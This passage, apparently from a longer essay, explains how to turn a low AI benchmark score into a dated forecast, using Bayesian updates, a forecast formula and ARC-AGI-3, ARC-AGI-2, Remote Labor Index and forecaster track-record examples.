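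How much extra work is likely to reveal also depends on how much the developer has already done. In 2024, METR measured this on 195 agent tasks, such as repairing servers and answering science questions. OpenAI's post-training had raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools. It also had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step and take the one rated highest by a model trained on 8,947 human ratings. Together these changes added 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

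That study has since been superseded. METR's newer comparisons, including its 2026 check of harnesses, use time horizons, which express how long a task an agent can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. Researchers now use experiments with hidden skills to estimate how often a recovery method works. The old study's small second gain came from an agent that OpenAI had already trained for such work, which still suggests to a forecaster that further tests are most valuable in domains the developer has neglected.

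### When failure is strong evidence of absence

A failed test is strong evidence against a latent skill if the same procedure has reliably recovered known skills from similar models on similar tasks. If the procedure's measured sensitivity is 0.95 and f is still 0.05, failure lowers the probability from 48% to about 5%. A tester can add a positive control by running the same code, examples and grader on a model known to have the skill in latent form. If that run fails too, something is probably wrong with the test.

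The tester has to fix faults in the original setup before testing the fine-tuned model. If that model runs in a harness with a 50% chance of blocking the skill, the test's sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and a failure leaves the probability that the model has the skill at 37% instead of 16%. The tester should also check that the training worked. If the model still can't reproduce the format of its training examples, the tester should fix the training before drawing any conclusion about the skill.

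Failures on different tests may not be independent. Suppose worked examples would recover 40% of latent skills, and fine-tuning would recover 80%, including all of that 40%. If both tests fail, the probability of a latent skill is still about 16%, because the failure of the worked examples adds almost nothing once fine-tuning has failed. Treating the tests as independent would wrongly give 11%. Together, failures are stronger evidence against a latent skill when the methods have different weaknesses, such as fine-tuning on expert solutions and reinforcement learning with a reliable grader.

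The learning curve can help explain a failure. If scores stay flat through several well-run attempts, that is good evidence the capability isn't latent within the budget. If scores are still rising when the examples run out, the model has missed T, but a somewhat larger budget might be enough.

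## Turning the updated belief into a dated forecast

The updated belief is about one set of released weights, but most forecasting questions are about whatever models exist by some date. Someone still has to elicit any latent skill in today's model, and the next model may have the skill even if today's lacks it. The belief is therefore only one input to the forecast, and often not the most influential.

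A dated forecast should state the test, the threshold, the deadline, which systems count and which harness they may use. The choice of harness can change the outcome. In ARC Prize's results for 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves, but 70.3% with the Standard harness. A question with a 90% threshold would resolve "yes" only with the Provider Adapter.

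### The forecast formula

Before the deadline, developers either turn to the domain or they don't. Let r be the chance that they do. If they do, let q₁ be their chance of reaching T when the skill is already latent, and q₀ their chance when it isn't. If they don't, let g be the chance that general progress takes a model past T regardless. With L for the belief that the skill is latent,

forecast = r × [L × q₁ + (1 − L) × q₀] + (1 − r) × g

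Take the neglected domain with weak elicitation, where a low score left L at 48%. Suppose r is 0.5, q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.3 and g is 0.25. Then

0.5 × (0.48 × 0.9 + 0.52 × 0.3) + 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.42

The forecast is 42%. The value of q₁ is 0.9 rather than 1 because a developer may start too late or find that its gains disappear under the official test conditions. The value of q₀ is 0.3 because developers with enough data can sometimes teach the skill from scratch.

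General progress should also work better when the skill is latent, so the value of g needs a check. A g of 0.25 could be an average of 0.40 if the skill is latent and 0.11 if it isn't, weighted by 48% and 52%. The 0.11 is below the q₀ of 0.3, as it should be, because working on a domain should be more effective than ignoring it. A forecaster who changes L a lot should recalculate g.

In the targeted domain, a low score left L at 9%. Developers are already working there, so r is 1 and g drops out. With the same success rates, the forecast is

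0.09 × 0.9 + 0.91 × 0.3 ≈ 0.35

The beliefs differ by 39 percentage points, but the forecasts differ by only about 7. A latent skill raises the chance of success by only 0.6, from 0.3 to 0.9, and in the neglected domain it does so only if developers work on it, which has a probability of 0.5. The extra 39 points of belief therefore add 39 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 12 points, to the forecast. Developers are certain to be working on the targeted domain, which offsets 5 of those points.

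Using the same success rates in both domains probably makes the forecast for the targeted domain too high. If developers have trained a model heavily in a domain and it still scores low, the missing skill may be unusually hard to teach. Lowering q₀ to 0.15 for the targeted domain reduces its forecast from 35% to 22%.

A low score can also raise r. Developers may ignore an obscure test that their models fail, but they have more reason to work on a famous one, because failing it is embarrassing and there is sometimes prize money for doing well. A widely reported failure could therefore slightly lower belief in today's model while raising the forecast for next year's.

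### ARC-AGI-3 as it looked in March 2026

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, when the best frontier models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Suppose a forecaster had to predict that week whether any public model would score at least 50% on the semi-private games, with the official harness, by 30 November.

Because this question is about what developers will do, the effort budget should be a developer's. Let it be $5 million of reinforcement learning on computer-generated games in the same style. That is more than the default budget, and the prior should be higher to match. An earlier estimate gave Opus 4.6 a 70% chance of reaching 50% with $10 million of such training, so 60% is reasonable for half the money. With a sensitivity of 0.10 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, the usual likelihood ratio for a low score is 0.90/0.98, and

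prior odds 1.5 × 0.92 ≈ 1.38, or a probability of 58%

The four labs' failures count as roughly one observation, because all their models used the same harness. Putting 58% into the forecast formula with the same r, q₁, q₀ and g gives a forecast of 45%.

| Input | Value | What supported it in March 2026 | How hindsight could bias it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 60% | Models were strong at programming and improving at static ARC puzzles, and a program can check who won | Models now play the games well, so 90% looks obvious |
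| h (setup blocks the skill) | 0.3 | Every frame has 4,096 cells, which strains a model's memory in a long game | OpenAI's July findings suggest 0.6 |
| a (developer effort already shows the skill) | 0.1 | Nobody pays for game-playing, and the format was new | The failures themselves make effort look absent |
| e (elicitation shows the skill) | 0.05 | ARC Prize used one plain prompt and no tools | Later harnesses make the plain prompt look worse than it did |
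| f (false high score) | 0.02 | Luck rarely gets past an opening level | Little effect |
| r (developers turn to the games) | 0.5 | Four labs had reported earlier ARC scores, but the games have no customers | Labs later publicised their results, which suggests 0.9 |
| q₁ and q₀ (success with effort) | 0.9 and 0.3 | Developers had trained models on many other checkable tasks | Fast success makes eight months look like plenty of time |
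| g (general progress suffices) | 0.25 | ARC-AGI-2 scores had risen quickly, but not to 50% in eight months | Later models' scores make general progress look sufficient |

Together, h, a and e give the sensitivity of 0.10. Hindsight about the harness has little effect, since raising h to 0.6 moves the posterior only from 58% to 59%. Hindsight about the prior and about developers' plans distorts the forecast far more. Setting both the prior and r to 0.9 raises it from 45% to 78%, and someone who knew the answer would feel justified in making each change.

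Some inputs may be too high even without hindsight. A lab has to notice the benchmark, build games, train a model and release it within eight months, so 0.9 may be too high for q₁. Lowering it to 0.7 gives a forecast of 39%. A forecaster who kept to the default budget, with a prior of 26% for an unfamiliar kind of interaction, would have ended at 24% after the low score and forecast 35%. In both versions, the low score changed belief by only about two points.

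The cut-off date also limits which facts the forecast can use. *ARC-AGI-3* is dated 20 April 2026, so its finding that one harness helped Opus 4.6 succeed at one game but not another may not have been available in March. The results of the summer 2025 preview competition were available by then. The winner, a small neural network that learned which moves changed the screen, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Because it mostly searched for lucky combinations, its score shows that a program could make progress without understanding the games, and should hardly affect the prior for language models.

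### What the same weights could do, and what later models did

The question resolved "yes" in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. The next table lists scores on the semi-private games, all with that harness, so the gains come from the models.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Score, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
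| Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% |

These results support the forecast, but they don't confirm the 58%, which was about the March models. The closest evidence on that is from GPT-5.5, a slightly later OpenAI model that scored 0.43% on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's tests. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that the model reached 50.2% on the 25 public games when a harness let it write each game's rules as code and store what it learned in a structured memory. Replacing that memory with plain text files reduced the score to 38.4%. With the complete harness, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 85.1% on the same games.

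A model of nearly the March generation narrowly passed 50%, with help built for this kind of game and on games that anyone could study beforehand. This somewhat supports the idea that several weeks of harness work can bring out a latent skill. It doesn't settle the hypothesis about the semi-private games, and spending $5 million on training the March weights would be a much better test.

The outcome is also weak evidence about the method. Someone who treated the March failure as strong evidence, with a sensitivity of 0.90, would have lowered L from 60% to 13% and forecast 31%. The "yes" favours the 45% forecast over the 31% forecast by 45 to 31, a ratio of about 1.4. It would take many such questions to show which forecaster was better.

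It is also unclear from the record whether developers trained on similar games or whether general progress was enough. There is a hint in ARC Prize's results table, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at static puzzles evidently didn't carry over to the games by itself. But the table doesn't separate results by harness, so part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 could come from different test setups, and Sonnet may also be better at long tasks.

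### Five years at the bottom, then a jump

ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 set of static grid puzzles, shows that a low score can last for years and then stop being informative within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview version of o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power per task.

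Only the last 12 points came from the same model scoring higher. The other 70 or so are the difference between GPT-4o and a new model, which OpenAI trained in a new way with data that included 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without those puzzles, so it couldn't tell how much they contributed. The jump is good evidence that developers can raise a low score quickly once they find a suitable method, but weak evidence that GPT-4o had the skill all along.

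The forecast also depends on which systems count. Brute-force program search, with no language model, had already reached about 20% in a 2020 competition, and by the end of 2024 a large ensemble of cheap competition entries could score 81%. A forecast about "any program" would therefore have looked quite different from one about language models on the same puzzles.

The same pattern recurred faster on ARC-AGI-2. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 3% on these harder puzzles, which people solve 60% of the time on average. Some commentators took this as clear evidence that frontier models were far from human-level general intelligence. Their reading was a fair description of o3's default performance on unfamiliar puzzles but a poor guide to the next two years.

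| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | about 3% |
| December 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

Each row is a different model, so we can't tell from the table whether o3 had a latent skill. ARC Prize also suspects that models had absorbed a lot of ARC data by then, which would make part of the rise specific to these puzzles. That matters for a forecast of general reasoning based on the score, but not for a forecast of the score alone.

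Competition entries, which must run offline on limited hardware, rose too. The winning private score went from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

### Freelance work

Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

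A forecast that some agent would reach 30% within 13 months was right, and a forecast of 50% was wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 21% on the freelance projects, although it played nearly perfect ARC-AGI-3 games when its reasoning was preserved. That gap is a reason to be cautious about using one benchmark to forecast another. Freelance projects have many parts, long files and clients with their own tastes, and success at exactly scored games doesn't show how a model will handle them.

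Small early gains on a benchmark can be easy to underrate. Suppose a score rises from 2.5% to 5% in three months. Thirteen months after the first score, a straight line through the two scores reaches about 13%, while doubling the odds of success every three months gives about 34%. Progress may not follow either curve, but the choice between them affects the forecast more than most arguments about the first few points.

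### How forecasters did

Benjamin Todd made this mistake and later diagnosed it. His *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

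| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics problems | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that agents complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

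Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also didn't appreciate that on a steady logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%.

These results justify raising q₁, q₀ and g in domains where labs invest heavily, but they don't justify raising L everywhere. Mathematics and programming are among the most heavily trained domains, and most of the misses stem from the same faster progress, so they are far from independent. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

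Forecasts of AI progress can also be too fast. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described an unusually rapid path to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace. By July 2026 their preliminary estimate was 75%. The scenario was therefore too fast by perhaps a third, over a period when most forecasts were too slow.

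### Scores that stayed low

Base models, which answer without extended reasoning, are the clearest counterexample. ARC-AGI-1 had been public for more than six years by March 2026, and during most of that time developers made base models much larger and trained them on far more text. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest base models still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Someone who concluded in 2020 that scaling up base models wouldn't solve these puzzles was right, and each later low score was a reason to hold that view more strongly. But it would have been wrong to conclude that language models could never solve them, because reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning later enabled them to.

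Individual labs can also keep scoring low while others succeed. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3 in October 2026. xAI's Grok models rose from 0.10% in March to 10.05% in September, so at a 50% threshold, the March question had a different answer for "any lab" than for xAI. The low scores may reflect a lack of effort, skill or both, since neither company has an obvious commercial reason to care about the games.

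Lasting failures are rare among older benchmarks. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) collected reported scores and counted a benchmark as solved once any model reached 80%. Nearly every benchmark from before 2025 had passed that mark. Of the unsolved ones, 60% came from 2025 and 32% from 2024. Only two predated 2023, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, which both test video understanding. If those two make up the remaining 8%, there were about 25 unsolved benchmarks.

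It isn't clear that ActivityNet and EgoSchema resisted sustained effort by frontier developers. Developers may have reported few results on them, and errors in the answer key can put a score of 80% out of reach even for a perfect model. Programming is a stronger case, because developers had worked on it harder than on almost anything else, yet few scores on programming benchmarks exceeded 80%. This is probably partly because designers keep replacing tests that models have mastered with harder ones.

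Robotics provides a useful check from another field. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best system succeeds at least half the time on 90% of its tasks. Benchmarks that were hard at release took between 7 and 21 months to saturate. The newest, RoboDojo, had not saturated, but within four months of its release, the share of tasks on which the best system succeeded at least half the time had risen from 11% to 44%.

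### Why memory exaggerates

People remember the benchmarks on which scores rose dramatically, partly because journalists rarely write about a test that stays at 4%. Suppose 40 new benchmarks start below 5%, and models pass 50% on 12 of them within a year. The true success rate is 30%. If journalists cover 10 of those 12 and only 3 of the other 28, someone who reads all the coverage will see 10 successes in 13 cases, or 77%.

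A different selection happens before a benchmark is released. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, and cites advice from the benchmark designer Ofir Press to aim for questions so hard that even much better models would fail. Designers who follow this advice discard drafts that current models pass. Those models are therefore almost certain to score low at launch whether or not they have a latent skill, which pushes the score's likelihood ratio towards 1. The same low score from a model released a year later is much better evidence that the skill is missing, because designers did not select the test to be hard for that model.

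A forecaster must choose the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a base rate, using only what was known when each benchmark launched. For example, the forecaster might list every benchmark in a field that came out between two dates with a best score below 5%, then check whether each one reached the same threshold within the same number of months. The list must include benchmarks that researchers later abandoned.

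If the window is eight months, the list should exclude every benchmark released less than eight months ago, even those on which models have already passed the threshold. Keeping the recent successes and dropping the recent failures would inflate the rate. Related benchmarks should also get less weight than the same number of independent ones. The three ARC-AGI tests, for example, share a designer and attract the same labs.

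Even a rough reference class would have been useful in March 2026. A forecaster could have taken six benchmarks on which systems started low and checked whether systems did well on them within eight months of release.

| Benchmark | Done well within eight months? |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | No |
| ARC-AGI-2 | No, since the best single model was at 37.6% |
| SimplerEnv, Google Robot tasks | Yes, in 7 months |
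| SimplerEnv, WidowX tasks | No, 21 months |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised tasks | No, 16 months |
| LIBERO | Unclear, at most 12 months |

The threshold is 50% for the ARC tests and saturation, which is harder to reach, for the robotics tests. The cases also come from the sources rather than from a systematic search. With those reservations, the base rate is between one in six and two in six, or 17% to 33%. Averaging the midpoint, 25%, with the formula's 45% gives 35%. That forecast would have been further from the truth on ARC-AGI-3 than the formula's 45%, but raising the base rate after seeing the result would introduce the bias that the reference class is meant to prevent. Faster progress since 2024 was only a weak reason to go above 35% in March, because every "no" case except ARC-AGI-1 already dated from 2024 or later.

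In this class, models usually master a hard benchmark eventually, but only occasionally within eight months. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation, while keeping the test private had no reliable effect. A low score today should therefore count for less in a forecast for 2030 than in one for next spring.

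### Waiting for the next model

Developers can reach the same threshold by improving the harness or waiting for a better model, and waiting often works better. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that had several models attempt each puzzle in different formats and then judged their reasoning. Soon after the submission deadline in December 2025, new single models had narrowed the system's lead at a fraction of the cost. According to the paper, scores sometimes nearly double from one model to the next, and any fixed combination of models will probably lose much of its advantage as models improve.

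Good ideas from harnesses also tend to be built into the models themselves, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. *Tycho* (2026) found something similar on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that lets a model build a working program of each game. The GPT-6.2 models used only 4% to 6% fewer moves with that program than with direct reasoning, and letting the model decide when to build one cost 2.6 times as much as the plain version. Two Claude models almost never used the program-building tools unless the harness required them to.

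Elicitation can still produce a high score sooner. Tycho, a special harness, reached 100% on the public games with Opus 5 on 29 July 2026. GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on the semi-private games on 2 September, using only general-purpose settings. Setting aside the difference between the games, the special harness was about five weeks ahead. If such a harness costs a company $150,000, the five-week lead is worth it only if the product earns more than $30,000 a week.

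Waiting is a poorer plan for anyone without access to the newest models. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) got an open Qwen model to 75.56% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with one graphics card and nine hours. He used file-based notes, heavy compression of the model, faster software for running it and some reinforcement learning. Waiting also doesn't help a safety evaluator, who has to know what people can do with the model already released.

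Expensive elicitation results may be most useful to forecasters as an early sign of what models will soon do without special help. On ARC-AGI-2, a costly refinement system passed 50% in December 2025, and a single model scored 89.2% by the following June. On ARC-AGI-3, the delay was a matter of weeks. Two closely related benchmarks are limited evidence, but if a special harness takes today's model past T, forecasters should substantially raise their probability that some model will soon pass T without one, even if the default score is still close to zero.
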